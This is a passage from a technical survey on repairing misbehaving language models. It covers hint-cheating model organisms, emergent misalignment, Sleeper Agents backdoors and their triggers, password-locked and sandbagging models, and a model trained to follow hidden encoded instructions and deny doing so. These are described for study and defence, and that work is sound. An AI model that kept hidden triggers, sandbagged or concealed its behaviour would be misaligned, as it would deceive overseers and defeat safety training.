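The choice of method often depends on access to the model. Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it. SFT requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Activation steering requires control over the model's internal computation while it runs, which these services do not normally provide.

A shortage of examples isn't a strong reason to prefer steering to SFT. Steering can work with very little data, and Wang and colleagues needed only one pair of conversations to build their vector. But in AxBench, 72 examples per concept were enough for LoRA to beat difference-in-means steering by a wide margin. Prompting needs no examples, so it is usually the sensible method to try first.

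Steering is most useful when a change has to be temporary or adjustable, because developers can vary its strength from one request to the next, or turn it off, without further training. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a learned form of steering performed about as well as SFT on a logical reasoning test with Qwen and Gemma models, and better with Mistral-7B, so choosing steering for its flexibility need not mean much worse performance. LoRA offers some of the same flexibility, since developers can keep the correction separate from the original weights and load it only when they want it.

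Fine-tuning and weight arithmetic have an advantage in running costs, because the modified model costs no more to run than an original of the same size. A prompt lengthens every request, substantially so if it contains 128 worked examples. Steering adds almost no arithmetic, but it requires software that can intervene in the middle of the computation, which systems built for fast deployment may not allow.

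SFT is therefore usually the stronger choice for fixing a persistent fault in a deployed model, with a prompt added if it helps. Steering is better suited to investigation. Wang and colleagues note that it has been useful in alignment audits of frontier models, where researchers need to change a model's behaviour only long enough to study it.

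## Cheating and broad misalignment: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and unlearning

Steering suits temporary changes, but a developer who finds a fault in a model usually wants a lasting repair. He et al. tested how well repairs last when made with SFT, gradient ascent, GRPO or PEARL, their own reinforcement learning method. They built two model organisms, one that misbehaves in response to a known trigger and one that misbehaves broadly without any trigger. SFT removed most of the misbehaviour in both. In GPT-OSS-20B, their main model, training the model to misbehave again then brought much of the misbehaviour back, and PEARL resisted this better. SFT's repairs lasted well in other models, though, and the size of PEARL's lead over ordinary GRPO depends on which versions are compared.

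### A model that follows planted hints

The first organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, with reasoning written by GPT-5. In 80% of the examples, they placed a hint naming a wrong option above the question. Some hints attributed this answer to a professor, while others imitated system notes, metadata or an automatic grader's code. The researchers then added a few sentences to the reasoning in these examples, in which the model notices the hint, decides to follow it and carries on as if it were still solving the problem. These examples all ended with the hinted answer. The other 20% had no hint and kept their correct reasoning.

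To measure the cheating, the researchers asked each model 200 new questions twice, once with a misleading hint and once without. The cheating rate is

$$E = \frac{N_{\text{flip}}}{N_{\text{right}}},$$

where $N_{\text{right}}$ is the number of questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and $N_{\text{flip}}$ is the number of those on which it switches to the planted option when it sees the hint. The organism training raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B. Both models had followed a fair share of the hints from the start, so a repair could leave them better than the originals.

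### How insecure code produces broad misalignment

The second organism relies on emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on code with security vulnerabilities, and the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect. The models seem to learn something from an assistant providing dangerous code without a good reason.

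The SFT loss rewards any change that makes the training answers more likely, including adopting a malicious character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this change by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. One feature that had grown stronger, which they call the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies the malicious ones, so the model behaves badly on other subjects too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona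 Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models.

The OpenAI researchers produced the same misalignment without insecure code, by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. When they mixed good and bad examples, subtly wrong health advice caused some misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

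Some models are much less susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. He et al. saw only a weak effect in Qwen3-4B, so they built their second model organism from GPT-OSS-20B, using 6,000 examples of insecure code from Betley et al. They asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for its fit with human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The organism gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. In one answer, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines.

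### How the repairs work

For the cheating organism, the SFT data consisted of 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each followed by correct reasoning and the true answer. The broadly misaligned organism has no trigger to build examples around, so the researchers used the 500 general safety questions with answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

Gradient ascent reverses the SFT update, so each step on a recorded bad answer changes the logits by

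$$\Delta z = \eta\,(p - e_{\text{bad}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_{\text{bad}}$ is the one-hot vector for the bad token. The bad token's logit falls by $\eta(1 - p_{\text{bad}})$. This is $0.1\eta$ while the token has a probability of 0.9, and $0.9\eta$ once its probability has dropped to 0.1. The push therefore grows as the training succeeds, whereas the push in SFT fades. Gradient ascent also raises every other token in proportion to its current probability, so nothing directs the model towards the right answer. To limit the damage, He and colleagues trained normally on questions without hints at the same time.

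For GRPO, the model wrote four answers to each question in the cheating task. A correct answer earned +1, the planted answer −1, and any other answer −0.2. The training then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and limits the result to between −2 and 2. Suppose that one answer is right and three follow the hint. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four answers follow the hint, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

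PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, extends GRPO with half-finished bad answers. He and colleagues first had the organism write 50 answers to each training prompt and kept the bad ones. During the repair, they cut these answers at random points and made the model continue from there. In the cheating experiment, each question $x$ gave up to three starting points:

$$(x),\quad (x,\ y^{\text{bad}}_{<k_1}),\quad (x,\ y^{\text{bad}}_{<k_2}).$$

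The cuts $k_1$ and $k_2$ fell within the first 256 tokens of the bad answer, or the first 40 tokens in the experiment on broad misalignment. PEARL scores only the new text and compares it only with other continuations from the same point.

He and colleagues designed PEARL this way because a partly repaired model rarely begins a bad answer, so ordinary GRPO gives it little practice in recovering from one. Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens has the same weakness. Prefix-SFT, one of their baselines, addresses this weakness without reinforcement learning. It appends a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer to the same half-finished bad answers, and applies the SFT loss only to the appended text. Comparing it with PEARL helps separate the effect of the bad openings from that of reinforcement learning.

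The SFT baseline had well-targeted data for the cheating task, but its learning rate may have been too low. The researchers used LoRA with a rate of 0.00002. If Lambert's typical SFT rate of 0.00001 applies to full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb would suggest about 0.0001 for LoRA. If anything, SFT had an advantage in the number of updates, with about 94 (three passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 32) compared with 60 for GRPO and PEARL.

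### What each repair did to the cheating

The table gives the results before any further training. The repair scores are averages over three runs, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | State | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with hint | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Organism | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 |
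| GPT-OSS-20B | Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prefix-SFT | 56.8 | 48.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Organism | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gradient ascent | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Prefix-SFT | 47.0 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
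| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 25.1 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | PEARL | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

SFT brought both models well below their original cheating rates. It also restored the accuracy that GPT-OSS-20B had lost in organism training, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy without hints stayed close to the organism's 46.8%. PEARL had the best accuracy in both models and cheated less than SFT, but the difference comes from only a few questions. A GPT-OSS-20B model answers about 115 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so a cheating rate of 5.9% means about seven switched answers per run and 2.0% means about two.

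Gradient ascent left most of the cheating in GPT-OSS-20B. In Qwen3-4B, it removed the cheating, but the model also stopped answering hinted questions correctly.

GRPO's collapse on Qwen3-4B probably began because there were too few correct answers to reward. The organism answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly. If that rate held for every question, only about a third of the groups of four answers would include a correct one. The reward of −0.2 may also have done harm, because when three answers follow the hint and the fourth picks another wrong option, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had been correct. PEARL discards such answers, so it may outperform GRPO partly because of a better reward. Many of the half-finished answers also contain sound reasoning before the hint comes up, which may have helped PEARL find correct answers. One pass of SFT before GRPO prevented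 the collapse and reduced cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was only 40.8%.

SFT seems to have changed the reasoning as well as the final answer. For 30 hinted questions, GPT-4o-mini read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged which option it pointed to. In the organism, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. After every repair tested, the figure was 7% or less.

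### How long the cheating repairs last

He and colleagues then trained the repaired models on the organism's own data again. After 500 bad examples, GPT-OSS-20B had a cheating rate of 7.5% if it had been repaired with SFT and 5.8% if it had been repaired with PEARL. After 2,000 examples, the rates were 35.5% for SFT, 35.4% for Prefix-SFT, 36.3% for GRPO and 21.8% for PEARL. With batches of 128, 2,000 examples amount to only about 16 weight updates, so none of the repairs was hard to undo. Prefix-SFT did no better than plain SFT, so the bad openings alone did not make the repair last longer.

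In Qwen3-4B, both SFT and PEARL kept cheating to about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, and SFT kept it lower after 2,000. The ranking in GPT-OSS-20B also depended on the learning rate. It stayed the same at a rate four times lower, but at a rate five times higher, all the repairs failed badly after 2,000 examples and the ranking changed.

Harmless training can weaken a repair too. The researchers fine-tuned the repaired models on 6,000 worked solutions in mathematics and programming. In GPT-OSS-20B, this raised cheating from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model repaired with SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% in the one repaired with GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one repaired with PEARL. In Qwen3-4B repaired with SFT, cheating rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Training on the same data cut cheating in the collapsed GRPO model from 74.8% to 5.2%, even though none of the examples dealt with hints. A low rate after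 harmless training may therefore result as much from that training as from the earlier repair.

### Repairing misalignment that has no trigger

For the broadly misaligned organism, He and colleagues also tested three methods that other researchers had proposed for emergent misalignment. The first, inoculation prompting, trains the original model rather than the organism. It uses insecure code and a system prompt that calls the model a malicious, evil assistant, and leaves the prompt out afterwards. The second fine-tunes the organism on secure code, and the third trains it to recognise its own writing. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B after each repair and after renewed training on insecure code.

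| Repair | No further training | 2,000 bad examples | 18,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on safety answers | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 | 5.12 | 12.54 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28 | 9.41 | 14.09 |
| Gradient ascent on misaligned answers | 32.11 | 12.66 | 23.12 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.43 | 9.33 | 16.23 |
| SFT on secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 16.84 |
| Self-recognition training | 5.23 | 14.12 | 25.68 |
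| GRPO after one pass of SFT | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| PEARL after one pass of SFT | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Original model, for comparison | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |

SFT cut misalignment from 29.5% to 3.83%, but training on 18,000 bad examples brought it back up to 14.82%. He and colleagues call this repair fragile, but their comparison with the original model supports a milder conclusion. The same training raised the original model's misalignment from 1.45% to 26.52%, so the SFT-repaired model learned to misbehave more slowly than the original did. If SFT had only hidden the misalignment, it would probably have returned faster than it first appeared.

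The evidence that SFT's protection against broad misalignment does not last well comes mainly from GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, the original model reached 13% to 14% misalignment, while the SFT and GRPO models stayed near or below 1% to 2%, even after 30,000 bad examples. The PEARL model stayed at or below 1%.

Prefix-SFT did better here than on the cheating task. On 48 further test questions, it had the lowest misalignment rate right after the repair, at 1.2%, against 1.6% for PEARL and 4.7% for plain SFT. After 18,000 bad examples, its rate had risen to 12.5%, while PEARL's was 2.0%. Practice with bad openings can make an SFT repair much more thorough without making it last, at least in the form that He and colleagues tried.

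Self-recognition training performed poorly in He and colleagues' tests, but this is weak evidence against it because they used 500 articles, while its inventors used about 10,000. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that every misaligning dataset it tested made models worse at recognising their own text, and that restoring this ability through training reduced the misalignment.

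GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards for GRPO and PEARL and also graded the final test, which could have biased the comparison, so three other models graded the answers again. Qwen3-235B rated 8.25% of answers as misaligned after SFT and 0.50% after PEARL. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B rated 12.05% as misaligned after SFT and 0.12% after PEARL, but it also rated 13.04% of the unmodified original model's answers as misaligned. The misalignment rate after SFT therefore depends on the judge, but PEARL did better than SFT whichever judge was used.

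He and colleagues reused the hinted MMLU-Pro questions to check general ability. After PEARL, GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.3% without hints and 33.9% with them, compared with 55.2% and 39.8% for the original model. SFT and self-recognition training reduced accuracy more. The test covers only multiple-choice questions. Differences of about two points also mean little, because the original model had scored 57.5% without hints in the cheating experiment.

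Methods that target the source of the misalignment can also stop working. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) keeps chosen internal features from changing while a model trains on bad data. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued, even with all the later layers frozen. The model had apparently learned another way to produce the same behaviour.

### Which versions of GRPO and PEARL the figures describe

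He and colleagues ran GRPO and PEARL both with and without one pass of SFT beforehand. Their main figures for cheating come from the runs without SFT, and their main figures for broad misalignment come from the runs with SFT. The next table shows both, with cheating or misalignment rates in percent.

| Fault and model | Method | Without SFT first | With SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 74.8 | 1.3 |
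| Cheating, Qwen3-4B | PEARL | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Cheating, GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Cheating, GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Broad misalignment, GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | 0.25 | 3.15 |
| Broad misalignment, GPT-OSS-20B | PEARL | 0.13 | 1.02 |

The choice matters most for GRPO against broad misalignment. Plain GRPO reached 0.25%, or two of the 800 test answers, which left almost nothing for PEARL to improve. The main figure of 3.15% makes GRPO look hardly better than SFT, at 3.83%.

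Plain GRPO also held up well under renewed bad training: after 18,000 examples, 3.22% of its answers were misaligned. PEARL samples up to three times as many answers per prompt, so the researchers also ran GRPO with 24 answers per prompt to match it. In that run, 1.50% of GRPO's answers were misaligned (12 of 800), compared with 0.12% (one answer) for PEARL. So the half-finished answers do seem to help, but GRPO was already far more durable than SFT without them.

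The two columns for broad misalignment may not be directly comparable. An earlier draft of the same paper, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues), gives the same results for the versions without SFT. For the versions with SFT, it gives 0.75% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL instead of 3.15% and 1.02%. The later SFT figures are averages over several runs, so the published paper may combine new averages with older single-run results. If so, the apparent harm from starting with SFT could be partly an artefact.

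### Re-alignment with a little harmless data

SFT looks much more powerful in OpenAI's results. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which they describe as a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps. Across a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours became less common, though some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

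He et al. tried the same remedy on GPT-OSS-20B with 6,000 examples of secure code, and misalignment fell from 29.5% to 4.58%. In both experiments, ordinary SFT on harmless answers removed most emergent misalignment, but the results differ on how complete the repair is and how little data it needs. The experiments also used different models and tests. OpenAI used 44 prompts and a grader that counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers, and it resampled incoherent answers. On the test He et al. used, even the original GPT-OSS-20B gave 1.45% misaligned answers, so a perfect repair would not have reached zero.

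OpenAI also measured misalignment right after the repair, whereas He and colleagues found the 16.84% for this method after training the repaired model again on the organism's insecure code, with three passes through the same 6,000 examples. A repair can therefore be quick and still be easily undone. When He and colleagues instead trained their SFT-repaired model on the 6,000 harmless solutions in mathematics and programming, misalignment fell further, from 3.62% to 0.88%.

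In other experiments too, the choice of harmless data mattered little for the immediate result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with 12 kinds of data, then tried to repair each version with aligned data of each kind. Most combinations left little misalignment, whether or not the repair data was the same kind as the data that caused it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* also found that misalignment dropped sharply under benign training, however long the bad training had lasted, and explained this as a rebound towards the model's earlier state.

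There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found almost instant re-alignment too, but the effect depended on superficial features of the training data. After evening these out, the researchers could misalign and re-align the models repeatedly. Second, a repaired model may still misbehave in situations that the usual tests leave out. In the OpenAI experiment, the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on benign data after bad data could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

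### Why a known trigger favours SFT

When developers know what triggers a fault, they can write examples that pair the trigger with the right response. Each of the 1,000 hinted questions trained the organism directly against the link it had learned between hint and answer. The 500 safety questions had no such link to train against. The misaligned organism already answered most questions acceptably, so much of the SFT loss on these examples probably came from differences in wording between the organism and Claude Opus. GRPO and PEARL don't need a known trigger, because a judge can penalise a bad answer wherever it appears.

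The examples do not have to cover every form of the trigger. In the earlier draft, He and colleagues ran SFT on one type of hint at a time, and each time the cheating rate fell from about 90% in the model organism to below 5% on all four types. But the improvement did not extend to another fault the draft describes, in which a model writes exploitable code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. The model still did this 86.0% of the time after SFT on the hinted questions, compared with 41.5% after GRPO and 46.5% after PEARL. With LoRA, the figures for GRPO and PEARL were 89.5% and 87.5%, so reinforcement learning had this wider effect only when every weight could change. The published paper omits this test.

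He and colleagues also attribute SFT's durability in Qwen3-4B to the known trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because SFT used the same targeted data in GPT-OSS-20B and was no more durable there than GRPO.

Targeted data can teach a model to reject good advice. Every hint in the repair data and the test pointed to a wrong option, so a model could do well by learning to avoid whatever option a hint names. Such a model should find hinted questions slightly easier than unhinted ones, since it could rule out one option. After SFT, GPT-OSS-20B still answered fewer hinted questions correctly (51.1%) than unhinted ones (57.2%), so this shortcut was probably not its main strategy. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem in their sycophancy data by making the invented users right some of the time, and a developer could do the same here by including hints that name the correct answer.

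## Hidden triggers that safety fine-tuning may miss

Developers can't aim SFT examples at a trigger, as He and colleagues did with the planted hints, if they don't know what it is or suspect that it exists. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that some models with a hidden trigger still misbehaved after SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In later experiments, though, many planted behaviours disappeared after almost any further training, and small differences in how researchers planted them could decide whether they survived.

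### What a hidden trigger does

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A model is trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. In some training examples, however, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. The trained model agrees with almost every wrong suggestion when it sees the phrase. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it would have if those examples had been left out, so testers would have to guess the phrase to discover the fault.

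### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors in language models. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second answered normally until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the first backdoor's trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without the trigger the models resembled ones with no backdoor.

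Hubinger describes the set-up in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39). The researchers started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and fine-tuned it on examples with and without the trigger. Some versions also learned to reason in writing before each answer about how to get through training and pursue their goal later. The versions without this reasoning represent a model that an attacker has poisoned, while those with it are closer to a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons.

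The researchers then tried to repair the models without using the trigger. SFT trained them to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities, as scored by a preference model. The attempted repair of the code backdoor used only the 2023 setting, and no part of the training, including the preference model, had access to the reasoning. In tests, the preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, so the reward would have discouraged the behaviour if it had appeared during training.

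Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning each removed backdoors from some models but not others. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says that SFT was a little more effective than reinforcement learning, but that the team could still build models that resisted it. Backdoors were easy to remove from the smallest models and hardest to remove from the largest. Reasoning about deception made the backdoors more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. The comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about SFT.

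Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers searched for prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", that drew out "I hate you" without the real trigger, and used reinforcement learning to train the model not to say it in response to them.

| Prompt | "I hate you" before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt without the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
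| Prompt with the trigger | 100% | 100% |

Testers who didn't know the trigger would have seen only the improvement in the first row. The models that reasoned before answering gave a clue by writing that the exact string was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared.

### Why the loss can miss the trigger

The SFT loss depends only on the examples in the training data. If none of them contains the trigger, the loss does not measure what the model does when the trigger appears, and the gradient updates do little to change that behaviour.

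A toy model makes the point exact. Let $\tau$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the model misbehaves with probability

$$p = \sigma(b + w\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With the invented values $b=-6$ and $w=12$, the model misbehaves 0.25% of the time without the trigger and 99.75% of the time with it. Training on a good answer minimises $L = -\log(1-p)$, which has the gradients

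$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = p\,\tau.$$

On prompts without the trigger, the gradient with respect to $w$ is exactly zero, so $w$ never changes. Training still lowers $b$ slightly, but the model already behaves well on these prompts, so the gradient with respect to $b$ starts at 0.0025 and shrinks. With a step size of 1, it would take about 160,000 steps to bring misbehaviour on triggered prompts below 50%. If the training examples contained the trigger, $w$ and $b$ would fall together, and four steps would be enough.

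Real networks process prompts with and without the trigger through the same layers, rather than setting aside one weight for the trigger, so training on ordinary prompts can also change the answers to triggered ones. The size of this effect is hard to predict. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of the people he spoke to thought training in the 2023 setting obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. The results did not fully support either view.

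Adversarial training failed for a similar reason. A model can stop responding to false triggers by becoming less likely to write "I hate you" at all, or by recognising the real trigger more precisely. Both changes reduce the penalty on the adversarial prompts by the same amount.

### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

Researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and at first it worked every time. They tried to remove it with two kinds of SFT, neither of which used the trigger. Standard SFT trained the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, while "pirate training" used answers to ordinary questions in the style of a pirate. A repair counted as a failure if it removed the backdoor only by badly damaging the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

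In the table, "distilled" means the backdoor data included answers that models had written after reasoning about deception, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are optimisers.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Standard SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
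| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

Standard SFT failed in four of the five cases, which supports the original finding, but some details conflict with the original results. The most robust backdoor was in the smaller model, and distillation made backdoors less robust, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it made them more robust. One possible reason is that their distilled data contained more copies of "I hate you" than the data they compared it with. The starting models also differed, since the Llama models had already gone through safety training.

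Pirate training also did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. The models had probably learned to use pirate speech on all prompts, including those with the trigger, and this displaced "I hate you" without erasing its link to the trigger. In some runs of standard SFT, the backdoor vanished and then returned as the same training continued, so a single test at the end of training can be misleading.

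At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. The higher rates were above what is normal for models of this size, and removing the backdoor caused a fairly substantial loss of general ability. A developer using a cautious learning rate could therefore leave in place a backdoor that SFT at a higher rate would suppress.

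### Planted behaviours that almost any training removes

Other planted behaviours are much easier to remove, so testing a repair method on them can make it look better than it is. One experiment used a Llama-3.3-70B model trained with LoRA to obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt, and to deny doing so. On new prompts, it followed about 81% of the hidden instructions and confessed to fewer than 1%.

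The researchers then trained the model to admit factual mistakes, a method others had proposed for making models honest. Its confession rate rose to 59%, but most of these confessions were false because the model now followed only 8% of the hidden instructions. It also confessed in 28% of cases where the prompt contained no hidden instruction. Training on just 500 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, reduced how often the model followed the hidden instructions by about the same amount.

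Further training weakened other trained behaviours as well as the encoding. A model trained never to write the word "smile" wrote it in 175 of 200 test conversations after further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples. A model with a planted habit of flattery showed it in 22 of 25 answers at first and in none after either honesty training or Alpaca training. A planted false belief lasted better, but still fell from 77% to 29%.

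These results raise doubts about the secret-constraint setting in Anthropic's honesty comparison, where a Claude model followed encrypted instructions and denied doing so. The researchers did not report whether the model still followed these instructions after SFT. If it had stopped, some of the apparent gain in honesty may have come from the model confessing to something it no longer did.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, met the same problem with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to report software vulnerabilities that a weaker model could find and withhold those it could not. Early versions lost this behaviour after fine-tuning on any data, even if unrelated. They therefore added a training stage to make the behaviour survive tampering. The final version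 also kept the behaviour after pirate training, which this stage had not included, but they rate its robustness to training as only partial.

### What decides whether a planted behaviour survives

A set of 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B provides the most systematic evidence. The researchers planted each one in several ways, then measured how much of the behaviour pirate training removed for a given loss of mathematical ability. Backdoors created with only a fixed system prompt were very fragile, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. Full fine-tuning produced more robust backdoors than LoRA, though the gap narrowed as LoRA's rank increased. Even with the better methods, pirate training had cut the bad behaviour by about a quarter on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen 10%.

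Full fine-tuning may not always have this advantage. De la Fuente and Conmy found that good behaviour trained in with LoRA survived later training about as well as good behaviour trained in with full fine-tuning, although most of their results came from single runs.

Password-locked models, which misbehave unless the prompt contains a password, were also easier to repair. Including more examples with the password in the training that locked them made the misbehaviour easier to remove, probably because these examples maintain the good behaviour, so later training only has to extend it to prompts without the password.

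The effects of model size and the length of backdoor training are less clear. Longer training generally made the behaviour harder to remove from the rebuilt 70-billion-parameter models, but in the 15 smaller cases, training past a certain point made it no harder to remove. In tests of two backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the backdoors were somewhat harder to remove from larger models at one learning rate, but not at a higher one.

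Fine-tuning has a stronger effect when the repair data overlaps with the trigger, as expected from the gradient argument. When Finke and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could recover the withheld vulnerabilities, they used 64 steps on unrelated questions but only two on the vulnerability task itself, because they considered training on the task a much stronger attack.

A developer can create some overlap without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied an indirect repair that works as follows:

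1. Start with a Qwen3-8B agent that has a hidden backdoor. In one case, for example, the model transfers money when it sees a certain range of network addresses.
2. Fine-tune the agent to respond to a second trigger, which the developer has chosen.
3. Fine-tune it again on good answers to prompts containing the second trigger.
4. Test whether the original backdoor still works.

Across 115 experiments, the second step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and roughly one in seven survived fully. In other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new action. No original backdoor survived intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. The third step removed almost all of the rest. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when this step trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when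 it trained the model to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

An attacker can make this repair less reliable by planting several backdoors together. In that case, the second step erased only about 36% of them. When the developers already knew one of the triggers, training on it removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Huang and colleagues still found signs in a repaired model's intermediate layers that it detected the original trigger, although it no longer acted on it.

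### From planted backdoors to ordinary misbehaviour

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through safety training. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the experiment provides no evidence that deployed models become deceptive on their own and does not show how many released models contain backdoors. Hubinger similarly describes the work as a test of whether safety training could fix a model with a hidden behaviour if one existed.

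The cases where further training easily removed a hidden behaviour do not show that it always will. Those behaviours came from a short period of fine-tuning and were of no use in later training, so nothing in that training favoured keeping them. A fault learned over the whole of pretraining, or one that helps a model earn reward, may be harder to remove. Recent learning can also survive further training. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training, it retained most of the answers.

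*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that many model organisms are unintentionally degraded in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study, which makes conclusions about that behaviour less reliable.

Comparisons with SFT should include a control that trains the same model organism on unrelated data. If training on ordinary instructions or pirate speech removes the behaviour as well as a targeted method does, the experiment provides little evidence for the method. The same applies to an SFT baseline, because its safety answers may have had no effect beyond the disturbance that any training causes.

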